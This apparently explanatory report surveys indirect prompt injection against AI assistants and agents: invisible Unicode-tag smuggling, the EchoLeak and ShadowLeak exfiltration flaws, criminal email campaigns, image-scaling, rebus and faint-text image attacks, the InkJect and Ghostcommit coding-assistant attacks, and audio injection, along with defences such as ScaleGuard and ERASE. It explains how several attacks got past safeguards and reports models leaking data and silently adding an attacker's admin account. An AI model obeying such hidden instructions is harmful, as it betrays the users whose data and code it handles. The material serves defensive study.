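Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a group of characters called tags, which duplicate the ordinary English letters, digits and punctuation marks but are invisible in most fonts. Unicode's designers intended them to mark the language of a text. That use has largely died out, and the only routine use left in email is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales. Microsoft (2026) explains that a string of tags can spell out a message that is invisible on the screen but that a language model may read as text. Security researchers call this ASCII smuggling, after the basic character set that the tags copy. It needs no special file format, since tags can go almost anywhere that text can.

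Companies have disagreed about whether this is a vulnerability. On 18 September 2025 the security company FireTail reported to Google that attackers could exploit the difference between what a user sees and what Gemini reads by putting instructions in invisible characters. According to BeyondMachines, Google declined to fix this and classified it as social engineering, a term for attacks that work by deceiving a person. By contrast, Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that Sourcegraph fixed a similar problem in its coding agent, Amp, which interpreted invisible characters in harmless-looking text as instructions. The same post warns that many other applications have this weakness when they use a model that can read the characters, such as Claude.

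Sourcegraph's response looks better than Google's. Google's classification of the attack as social engineering makes some sense if the user has to be talked into pasting a stranger's text into a chatbot. But social engineering normally leaves the victim something to notice, and these characters are invisible. An assistant that reads incoming mail also doesn't need anyone to paste anything. Removing the characters is easy, since a filter can make an exception for the three flags, and Microsoft recommends removing them before email reaches an AI system.

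Invisible characters don't prove that anyone is attacking an AI system, however. Microsoft had built a detector for instructions hidden in this way, and on 9 February 2026 the number of emails it flagged jumped from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million. Microsoft's researchers examined a sample and found no hidden instructions. The senders of a phishing campaign about business loans had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that spam filters wouldn't recognise the words. The campaign used this method heavily for about three months. Microsoft reports that over 99% of the messages triggered another defence, such as a check on the sender's reputation.

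A misleading font shows every character but makes some look like others. Web pages and office files can include their own fonts, so a page could store one sentence and display another, much as with the altered fonts in PDFs. None of the delivery methods Unit 42 describes depends on this. Unit 42 did find a simpler method, in which the attacker swaps a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". People and many models can still read the word, but a filter searching for the exact spelling can't find it.

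### EchoLeak

Most of the tests described so far were meant to make a model read or say something. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let an outsider make the assistant give away a company's data.

Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mailbox, files and chats and putting whatever seems relevant into the model's prompt. Researchers at Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found that an email from a stranger could end up in that prompt alongside confidential material. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is their account of the finding.

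The attacker only had to send an email. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the message. The email's instructions then led the model, a version of GPT-4, to pick out the most sensitive information in its prompt and include it in the web address of an image in the answer. When the answer appeared, the recipient's browser tried to load the image, which set off a request that carried the information to the attacker. Anything in the prompt could leak this way, including the chat history and internal files that Copilot had retrieved.

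Microsoft had safeguards against each stage of the attack. A classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the attacker's were worded as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned AI. Another program removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it didn't recognise every way of writing a link. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from elsewhere on request. The attacker also wrote in the email that nobody should refer to it, so Copilot didn't list it as a source.

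The first of these gaps is the hardest to close. Companies can correct a list of approved addresses, but a request to compile some files is normal in an email. Ravia therefore proposes checking which data the instructions target. He uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it, which a stranger's message should never be able to do. Ravia's company sells protection against such violations, but the distinction is useful because it depends on where a text came from rather than how suspicious it sounds.

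According to Reddy and Gujral (2025) in *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished repairing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made it public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations, which makes the assistant safer but leaves it with less information.

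Microsoft gave the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is fair in that it worked against a commercial product, but the only people known to have used it are those who discovered it.

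*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail. An email contained visually hidden instructions for the agent to search the inbox for sensitive information and then visit a web address containing what it had found. The victim's browser started the transfer in EchoLeak by requesting the image from the Teams service, but in ShadowLeak the request came from the servers running the agent, so an employer monitoring its staff's computers might have seen no sign of the theft.

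Companies don't always explain such flaws in this much detail. In 2026 Microsoft published an advisory about another weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network. Microsoft had already fixed it and told users they didn't need to do anything. In a one-sentence description, Microsoft called the flaw command injection but didn't say what kind of file or message was involved or what the victim had to do. Customers can't examine the fix as they could an update to their own software, because it was made on Microsoft's servers. They also have reason to expect more fixes. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that companies can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on.

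### Criminal use in 2026

Attackers were certainly trying prompt injection in 2026, but there is little evidence that they often succeeded. The best view of the open web comes from Google, whose researchers searched Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. They looked for known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. A simple search was useless on its own, because most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. (Unit 42's report, which reproduces several real examples, opens with a notice asking AI agents not to obey them.)

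Most of the genuine cases were pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and some looked like experiments by the website's owner. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so the size of the problem is unclear. The archive also leaves out most social media.

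Unit 42's survey sounds more alarming, partly because of how it measures severity. Unit 42 had little information about which attacks worked, so it graded them by what the attacker intended. A line telling an AI system to delete its database counts as critical even if no system would obey it, and such destructive attempts made up 14.2% of the total. The largest group, at 28.6%, only tried to make the model produce something irrelevant. Some pages tried to get money, including one that tried to make an agent send $5,000 to a PayPal account. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler later found sites using hidden text to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

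Prompt injection in email has usually targeted security software rather than the recipient's assistant. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, say that almost all the prompt injection their company, Sublime Security, sees in real attacks is meant to make AI scanners declare a message safe. In the campaign they describe, a fake invitation to review a document led to a page that stole passwords. Below the invitation, after a long blank space, the emails contained small print designed to confuse an AI scanner, followed by an unrelated email thread. Sublime's scanner still flagged the messages.

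Some of these emails contain no instructions and instead use content substitution to fool a filter. Sublime Security found attackers padding their messages with text from a legitimate newsletter, hoping a filter would judge the whole message harmless. A researcher named Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen cases of a similar tactic in a single week, with the padding in type too small to read, but had not seen it work. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* argues that most of the invisible text security teams encounter is this older kind of filter evasion, and becomes prompt injection only when it instructs a model. Counts that combine the two will make prompt injection look more common than it is.

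By October 2026, criminals were also writing emails to mislead the AI assistants that people use to read their mail. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign found by Barracuda, another email security company. The message looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader. Hidden text was meant to make an AI summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the reader overlooked the email itself. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

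In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes an invoice fraud that Sublime observed on 22 October and that similarly targeted both people and machines. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, demanded about $88,000 on behalf of a cybersecurity company and offered a discount that would soon expire. They also contained an instruction for email agents, which the senders had written in invisible Unicode tags and hidden with styling. In the loan campaign, by contrast, the invisible characters contained no message for a machine.

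These reports show what the attackers sent, but not that any assistant followed the instructions. In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler l’IA d’entreprise* (2026) reported only a handful of documented victims. Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks, which makes their admissions that they have seen few succeed more believable.

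Criminals can also buy software that generates emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with injected instructions. In July 2026 Proofpoint found such tools advertised on underground forums at prices starting around $150 a month. Some sellers also planned to put instructions in online advertisements, where an AI agent browsing a legitimate website might read them. It is uncertain how well the tools work. One put its instruction in a part of a PDF that Proofpoint thought an agent might never process. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use hidden instructions in email regularly or on a large scale, and suggested that most have had little need to change their methods because deceiving people still works well enough.

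## How do instructions reach a model through an image?

A photograph or screenshot file contains only pixels and metadata, such as a caption or the camera's settings. It has no text layer for software to extract, so an instruction usually has to reach the model through the picture itself.

NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* explains how Meta's Llama 4, a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text), processes a picture. Software resizes the picture and cuts it into tiles, and an encoder turns small patches into lists of numbers. Another step converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words, and the model processes them in one sequence with the user's question. Training gives related images and words similar numbers, such as a patch showing a stop sign and the word "stop". This lets a chatbot read a menu or explain a chart, but it also means that an instruction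 in a picture reaches the model in much the same form as one the user typed.

### Text, patterns and picture puzzles

The simplest attack uses legible text on a sign, a poster or clothing. In one of NVIDIA's demonstrations, a person in a photograph wore a T-shirt with a line of code on it, and the model responded by writing the program. The user can see the shirt too, but people seldom think that lettering in the background of a photograph is an instruction to their chatbot.

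An attacker can also make the text too faint or too small for a person to notice, as Riley Goodside did with an apparently blank picture in 2023. Software can detect differences in colour that are too slight for people to see because images are stored as numbers. Models vary in whether their encoders preserve those differences.

Faint text is a particular problem for AI browsers, which look at web pages and can act on the user's behalf. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Willison discusses findings by the security team at Brave, a browser maker, about instructions that people can't see in the screenshots these products read. Brave considers indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers. If the user is signed in to a bank or an email account, asking the browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data.

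Other attacks work without lettering, by making many tiny changes to the pixels. The attacker calculates these changes so that together they push the model towards a chosen output, while the picture looks normal or slightly grainy to a person. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked LLaVA and PandaGPT this way in 2023. The calculation is easiest for someone who has a copy of the model, and a pattern that works on one model may fail on another. The pattern needn't correspond to any sentence, so a person may find no command even after enlarging the picture.

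In May 2026, researchers at Xidian University in China described a version of this attack called CrossMPI. According to an article on longform.social, its nearly invisible patterns change how a model interprets both the picture and the user's typed request. The user could ask an innocent question and get an answer to a different one.

In the fourth kind of attack, the instruction appears only after the system shrinks the image, so the attack depends more than the others on how the system preprocesses images.

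NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, has also shown that a picture can express an instruction without words. The team gave a model images of a printer, a person waving and a globe. The model solved them as a rebus and wrote a program that prints "Hello, World". Another set of icons led a model to delete a file. OCR finds no words in such pictures, so a guardrail that checks only text cannot detect the instruction.

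NVIDIA attributes this partly to how developers train newer models to reason about images, since one model's visible reasoning included a step about deciphering image puzzles. But NVIDIA published its demonstrations without success rates, and a user who gives a chatbot a row of icons may well want it to work out what they mean. A harder test would be to put a rebus in the corner of a report that the user wanted summarised, because the model would have to drop the user's task to follow the rebus.

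### Hidden text in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an injected instruction could make a model overlook a tumour. The researchers used images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, three for each of six image types: CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and tissue slides. They asked four models to describe each image. For the attacks, they added an instruction to the typed request, the image itself or another image sent just before it.

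| Model (versions from 2024) | Tumours missed without an injection | Tumours missed with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The models missed many tumours even without an attack, so Clusmann and colleagues counted only the additional misses as successes. By that measure, the attack success rate ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Opus to 67% for GPT-4o. These figures cover all three placements, including the typed one, so they don't measure image attacks alone. Instructions in the preceding image did less harm than those in the other two placements.

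For GPT-4o and Reka Core, faint or tiny lettering in the image was about as effective as large, clear lettering. Faint lettering affected the Claude models much less than clear lettering did. Claude 3 Opus missed 69% of tumours when the lettering was clear and 14% when it was faint, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 58% and 33%. The researchers measured whether the models reported the tumour, so it is unclear whether the Claude models failed to read the faint text or read it and ignored it. Claude 3 Opus also missed fewer tumours with faint lettering than with no injection (35%), which suggests that chance strongly affected results from so few images.

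Clusmann and colleagues tried to protect the models by instructing them to behave ethically, by having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer, and by doing both. None of these defenses helped three of the models, but the ethical instruction reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%.

An attacker would need access to the image before it gets to the model. The researchers suggest that this could happen at an outside clinic that supplies scans, or through a malicious browser extension on a doctor's computer. Someone with that access could also alter the scan itself, so the threat is less distinctive than it first appears. But typing a sentence takes less skill than convincingly faking healthy tissue.

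In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) added false captions to video clips of operations. In one part of the study, they asked four models whether ten clips showed bleeding, which all ten did. A conspicuous caption denying the bleeding reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 77%, and that of Qwen 2.5-VL from 100% to 42%.

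The researchers then disguised the false caption as the kind of device information that surgical screens normally display. Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered correctly 93% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini-high got only half the clips right, the same as with the conspicuous caption and down from 80% with no caption. False captions could also make the models report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%.

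These captions were a form of content substitution, since they stated something false and gave no instruction. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help either. With the conspicuous caption, it raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%. All these figures come from very few clips, and both medical studies used models that companies have since replaced.

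### Why the model's copy can differ from the user's

A phone photograph can contain more than ten million pixels. The more pixels a system keeps, the more patches the model has to process, which takes more time and money. Many older image-recognition systems also accepted pictures of only one size. Newer models are more flexible, but the software around them may still limit the dimensions and shrink larger pictures before passing them on.

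Suppose the software reduces a picture from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000. Each pixel in the smaller copy replaces a block of 16 in the original, and the software calculates its colour from the pixels in that area. This removes fine detail, which is usually harmless because the smaller copy still looks like the original.

Shrinking an image can create a pattern that nobody could see at full size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) compares this to reconstructing the design on a moving ribbon from samples taken at intervals. If the samples are too far apart, very different designs can produce the same result. An attacker can use this ambiguity to make a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows text when a particular system shrinks it.

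The user has little chance of noticing. A chatbot's website normally displays the picture as uploaded, but the model receives a copy that is shrunk afterwards, often on a server. A command-line tool may not display the picture at all.

### The Trail of Bits disclosure

Researchers had known since at least 2019 that shrinking an image could change what it appears to show. They mostly used this to fool object-recognition systems. On 21 August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that the same effect could deliver written instructions to commercial AI products.

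Its most serious demonstration made Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, send data from a user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The researchers had connected Gemini CLI to Zapier, a service that lets one application control another, and Zapier's default configuration approved every action without asking the user. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture and saw no preview. The shrunken copy contained the instructions that the assistant followed.

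Trail of Bits also got the attack to work on Gemini's website and API, on Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another AI assistant. The company singles out Vertex AI Studio, Google's platform for developers, because the screen there showed the full-size picture while the model worked from the smaller one, so anyone who checked the screen would have been falsely reassured.

Trail of Bits didn't publish success rates. It also had to work out how each product shrank images before attacking it, so an attacker couldn't use one image against all of them. Still, the demonstrations involved widely used products, not only research models, and the company says its testing found the weakness well beyond the products it named. It presented the work in December at Black Hat Europe, a security conference. The abstract, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025),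 extends the warning to other automatic conversions, including changes to audio files.

Trail of Bits advises companies not to shrink pictures and to limit the size of uploads instead. If a system must convert a picture, it should show the user the result, even in a command-line tool. Switching to a less vulnerable method of shrinking isn't a dependable fix, because attackers can adapt to that too. Above all, Trail of Bits recommends that text inside an image should not trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

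The last measure, confirmation, is probably the most useful. A preview helps only if people look at it carefully, and a size limit would annoy users with modern phones. Confirmation would also have stopped the calendar theft if the instruction had arrived in clear text or as a rebus, provided the user read the request before approving it.

### Reading an instruction and obeying it

Trail of Bits showed that the attack was possible but not how often a hidden instruction gets through. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two stages. It first tested whether models could read text that appeared when a picture shrank, and then whether agents acted on it.

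The researchers combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene, such as foliage or woven fabric, to make 300 pictures, each 512 × 512 pixels. They showed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash each picture at full size and in a smaller version, and asked the models to describe it and report any text. Gemini 3 Pro, which did not see the pictures, compared each description with the hidden instruction.

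Let *b*ᵣ be 1 if a model reports the hidden text when the picture measures *r* × *r* pixels, and 0 if it doesn't. With the smallest version, an attack succeeded if

*b*₅₁₂ = 0 and *b*₆₄ = 1

The attack success rate is the share of the 300 pictures in which the model missed the text at full size but found it in the shrunken version.

| Size after shrinking | Share of the original pixel count | Average success rate, four models |
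|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1.6% | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 6.3% | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 19% | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 43% | 5.60% |

At the smallest size, the models' results were fairly close, from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. The researchers had finished the pictures before testing them on any of the four models, and had used an older Qwen model to select their training examples, so the effect carried over to models from other companies.

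The 58.75% comes from an extreme setting, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a stress test. A chatbot that reduced every picture to 64 × 64 pixels would be almost useless for reading documents. The hidden text seldom emerged at more realistic sizes, but the researchers tested those sizes only with pictures designed for the extreme setting. Trail of Bits succeeded against commercial products because it matched its pictures to the way each product worked.

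The researchers also asked the models to look for text, which many users wouldn't do. Their test required a model to miss the text at full size, but they don't claim that a person would miss it. Someone who saw one of these pictures as a thumbnail might read the message easily.

In the second stage, Zhao and colleagues tested behaviour by sending two AI agents to web pages that contained the pictures, ordinary controls and elements belonging to the attacker. The agent using Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases, up from a baseline of 37.33%, and the agent using GPT-4o did so in 30.33%, up from 12.67%. But the Gemini agent took actions that served the attacker in only 4.00% of cases, compared with a baseline of 2.33%, and the GPT-4o agent did so in only 3.67%, compared with 1.67%.

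In 300 cases per agent, Gemini detected the instruction about 203 times and acted on it 12 times. The increase over the baseline was five cases for Gemini and six for GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the pictures can influence an agent but can't reliably take control of it, and the figures don't support a stronger conclusion.

The gap between 58.75% and about 4% shows why a study's definition of success matters. An agent that has read an instruction may recognise it as suspicious, stick to the user's task or lack the means to carry it out. An attacker could still do harm at the lower rate, since a picture on a busy website could reach many agents and a single transfer of money or data may be enough. That rate also doesn't apply to every system. In the Gemini CLI demonstration, the assistant had access to private data and permission to send it without asking.

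### ScaleGuard

Zhao and colleagues also tested defences, starting with common ways of cleaning up a picture, such as compressing it, smoothing it or covering parts of it at random. On a separate set of 100 attack pictures and an older Qwen model, 68% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and between 67% and 69% with one. The hidden text was designed to survive the loss of detail, so removing a little more made no difference.

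ScaleGuard, a defence against image-scaling attacks, makes nine smaller copies of a picture and compares the text in them with the text in the full-size version. If the same words keep appearing in the small copies but not in the original, ScaleGuard rejects the picture, because the attack depends on that difference.

ScaleGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% on 70 attack pictures. The researchers then trained the attack against the defence for one round, with full access to the detector. On 40 new pictures, the adapted attack succeeded 42.5% of the time without ScaleGuard and 15.0% with it. Adapting the pictures made them better at evading detection but less effective even without ScaleGuard. One round of training doesn't show how well ScaleGuard would hold up against a determined attacker, who would try more than once.

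ScaleGuard didn't reject any of the 70 harmless pictures in the main test. That is encouraging, but with so few pictures, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 4%, which would be a nuisance on a service that handles millions of images. The harmless pictures were counterparts of the attack pictures, and the researchers didn't test a wide range of ordinary photographs and documents. They don't report how much time ScaleGuard adds, but it has to examine ten versions of every picture.

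The idea behind this defence seems sound because it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious words. But it doesn't work against text that is legible at every size, and it isn't designed for a rebus or a false caption on a scan.

### Why Chameleon's 84.5% isn't comparable

A year earlier, *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) had reported a much higher success rate for a scaling attack, 84.5%. The two studies measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that Chameleon was the stronger attack or that models had improved since.

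Zeeshan and Satti counted an attack as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, such as changing how the model classified a picture or what it decided, even if the model didn't recover a hidden sentence. Zhao and colleagues required the model to report a particular text after the picture was shrunk, and to have missed that text before. Zeeshan and Satti's attack, Chameleon, adjusted each picture based on the target model's responses, for up to 50 rounds, whereas Zhao and colleagues fixed their pictures in advance. Chameleon's results come from 20 images and one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

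The way researchers judge a model's answers can greatly change the measured success rate of an attack. When Zhao and colleagues rechecked their ScaleGuard test with a stricter judge, the success rate without a defence fell from 61.4% to 15.7%, although the pictures and the model were the same. ScaleGuard still reduced the rate from 15.7% to 5.7%.

Chameleon's numbers also don't quite agree. The abstract gives a success rate of 84.5%, but the results section reports 87% for one version of the attack and 91% for the other. The abstract's comparison figure, 32.1% for attacks that don't adapt, doesn't appear in the results tables. The study gives some evidence that attackers benefit from seeing a model's responses, but 84.5% is not a sound estimate of how often scaling attacks work.

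### Attacks on coding assistants in July 2026

Coding assistants are attractive targets because they read files written by strangers and can change software. In demonstrations in July 2026, two groups each used images to make these assistants do something harmful.

*Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (Davison, 2026) describes a test of InkJect, an attack from DeepKeep, a company that sells AI security products. A developer asked a model to add a simple information page to a website. The model consulted a public code repository containing a picture with hidden instructions. It then added a login system with an administrator account the attacker could use, and gave the developer no sign that it had done anything extra. The developer never uploaded the picture and didn't have to open it.

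DeepKeep tested GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 with instructions hidden in images. It either made the text almost invisible or distorted it so that OCR couldn't read it but the models could. All four models followed the instructions in both forms, but would have refused the same commands in ordinary text, according to Antipov (2026) in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* ("A Blank-Looking Picture Is a Full Command for AI"), a report on the Russian site SecurityLab.

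The result would be important if it held generally, because it suggests that the models' training against injected text didn't fully extend to pictures. Davison also reports that success rates differed between models, but neither account gives the rates, so a model that obeyed once in fifty attempts and one that obeyed every time could both count as vulnerable. DeepKeep, which told OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem, has an obvious commercial interest in concluding that companies need specialised protection for images.

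Hyrax's *Ghostcommit* (2026) attributes the other attack, Ghostcommit, to the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, which published its work on 11 July. The attack begins with a pull request, a proposal to change a software project. Developers often have an AI tool review these proposals before accepting them.

When the researchers wrote a plain-text request to steal the project's secrets, the review tools Cursor Bugbot and CodeRabbit both marked it as a serious problem, according to the news site Cyber Security News. The researchers then moved the request into an image. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) explains that the researchers pointed to the image from a text file that gives coding assistants guidance about the project. The text file looked harmless on its own.

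The attack took effect later, when a developer asked a coding assistant for something unrelated. The assistant read the guidance, opened the picture and followed the instructions in it. It copied the contents of a file that holds passwords and access keys into the new code, disguised as a list of numbers. Anyone able to read the published code could then have recovered the passwords and keys. The attack works only if the project first accepts the proposed change, and a careful reviewer who opened the picture might reject it.

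The result depended heavily on the coding tool. Cursor and Google's Antigravity leaked the secrets with several different models, but Anthropic's Claude Code refused, even when it ran the same model as a tool that had leaked them. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* concludes that a tool's built-in security limits matter more than its model's training. NSFOCUS, Malwarebytes and Hyrax all sell security products or services, although none of them ran the experiment.

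The conclusion is reasonable for this attack, since only the tool changed in that comparison. Claude Code refused explicitly, so the model had presumably read the instruction in the image. The difference therefore probably came from the standing instructions or other safeguards around the model, not from how the tool converted the image.

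## How do instructions reach a model through sound or video?

A chatbot either transcribes a recording and gives the text to an ordinary language model, a design called a cascade, or feeds the sound directly to an audio-language model. Developers have been moving from cascades to direct systems. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift to the delay and the loss of acoustic detail that transcription causes.

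A transcript helps security because people and software can check it. A guardrail classifier can read it before the main model does, and a user can compare it with what they heard. Transcription doesn't remove a spoken instruction, though, and may reproduce it exactly. Earlier researchers also altered recordings to make speech-recognition software write down the wrong words, but those words would still be in the transcript, where a filter could look for them.

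A system that feeds sound directly to the model produces no transcript before the model responds. A company could run separate speech recognition alongside it, but that transcript may differ from what influenced the model. Direct systems can also need different instructions from cascades, which transcribe speech before passing it to the model. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, tells the model in a cascade to treat garbled words as a probable transcription error and ask the user to clarify. It omits this instruction for models that receive the sound directly.

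### Instructions that a listener can hear

The simplest audio attack is to speak the instruction in the recording. Hong, Ma and colleagues tested this in *Erase the Injected Region* (October 2026) on two small open models, the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Omni. They inserted computer-generated speech into sound clips and asked the models questions about the clips. The speech told the models to say a random string of characters, which made success easy to check.

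The smaller model followed the instruction at least partly in 18.4% of cases, and the larger one in 12.4%. The speech also reduced accuracy on the user's questions, from 60.6% to 25.9% for the smaller model and from 66.6% to 32.3% for the larger one. An attacker would therefore have succeeded more often at spoiling the answers than at controlling them.

Warnings in the prompt did not reliably protect the models. One warning reduced the smaller model's rate of following the injected instruction from 18.4% to 10.2% but raised the larger model's from 12.4% to 15.2%. Another raised the smaller model's rate and reduced the larger model's. Defences that changed the recording or the model were better at blocking the instruction, but some left the model unable to answer the user properly.

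| Defence (Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, audio) | Injected instruction followed, at least partly | User's question answered correctly despite the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | 25.9% |
| Added noise | 0.0% | 33.7% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 33.1% |
| SecOPD | 0.0% | 58.5% |
| ERASE | 0.0% | 60.1% |

*ARGUS* (2025) steers the model's internal representations while it is answering. ERASE, Hong and colleagues' own defence, retrains the model. During training, a frozen copy of the original model receives the recording with the injected speech silenced, while the model being trained receives the full recording and learns to match the copy's answers. During training, the developers need to know where the injected speech is in the recording, but they don't need to know this afterwards.

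Hong and colleagues also measured how much the injected speech still affected a model that didn't obey it. Let *Q* be the model's probabilities for the next token when it receives the attacked recording, and *S* its probabilities when silence replaces the injected speech. Their measure is

*D* = ½ [KL(*Q* ‖ *S*) + KL(*S* ‖ *Q*)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so *D* is zero if the injected speech makes no difference. *D* averaged 6.26 without a defence, 5.15 with ARGUS and 0.0095 with ERASE. ARGUS stopped the model from saying the attacker's string, but the injected speech still affected its answers. The damage may vary between models. In ARGUS's own evaluation, on Qwen2-Audio-7B, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 28.2% to 43.1%, fairly close to the model's 49.7% on clean recordings.

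ERASE had only a small advantage over SecOPD, a training method designed for text attacks, and on the larger model SecOPD was slightly more accurate under attack. Hong and colleagues used different instructions for training and testing, which makes the zeros more convincing. But they inserted the speech in the same general way both times and never revised the attack to get around the defence.

### Speaking over the user

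An attacker can reach a voice assistant without supplying a recording, because its microphone also picks up other people and nearby loudspeakers. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an outsider's instruction overlaps with the user's speech. Some added sounds were inaudible, some resembled noise, and others were audible speech that the user might not understand. The attack required no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

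The researchers tested 11 models in a simulated environment that recorded which tools each model tried to use. On average, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker's instruction in 69.1% of cases and GPT-4o Audio in 49.6%. Gemini 3 Pro completed 93% of users' requests without an attack but only 41% with one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of users' requests without an attack, so the low rate may partly reflect trouble following any spoken instruction.

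These models could misuse tools only inside the simulation, and another language model helped judge the results. Liu and colleagues caution that a recorded tool call doesn't prove a real product would carry out the same action. However, they got selected attacks to work on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone, and informed the vendors concerned.

Secret commands to voice assistants are older than today's chatbots. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2023) observed in *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* that improvements in commercial voice-control systems had weakened many of the known attacks. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that these improvements don't fully protect newer assistants.

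They also built a defence that separates overlapping sounds into two tracks and checks whether the quieter one seems to come from a different speaker. If it does, speech-recognition software transcribes that track, and the system blocks the request if the track contains meaningful speech. The defence reduced the average success rate across all attack types from 49% to about 14%.

The defence works best when the user is the only person talking. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. It is also less reliable if the attacker replays or clones the user's own voice. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious request, which seems sensible before a payment but would soon annoy users in a meeting.

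### Recordings that sound ordinary

The other kind of audio attack alters a recording to influence the model without including an instruction that a person would recognise. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) were the first to demonstrate this on a chatbot that accepts sound, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. PandaGPT produced a phishing message when the user asked it to describe one altered recording. Another made it keep mentioning Italy later in the conversation. The model could still answer questions about the original sound.

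Bagdasaryan and colleagues had first tried adding a spoken command, but this didn't work on PandaGPT. Its audio encoder compressed a whole recording into a representation the size of a single token, which probably left little room for the words. Newer models understand speech far better, so spoken commands can now work.

The 2023 study showed that the attack could work, but gave no success rates. The researchers didn't limit how much they changed the recordings or try to make the changes hard to hear. In the attacks that targeted later conversation, the injected instruction appeared in the model's first reply, where the user could read it.

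### AudioHijack

In April 2026, Chen and colleagues published AudioHijack, a much more thorough test of the same idea. The attacker could alter a recording but couldn't see or change what the user asked about it. The researchers tested 13 open audio-language models on requests that they hadn't used when preparing the recordings. They tried to cause six kinds of misbehaviour:

- claiming to be unable to hear the recording
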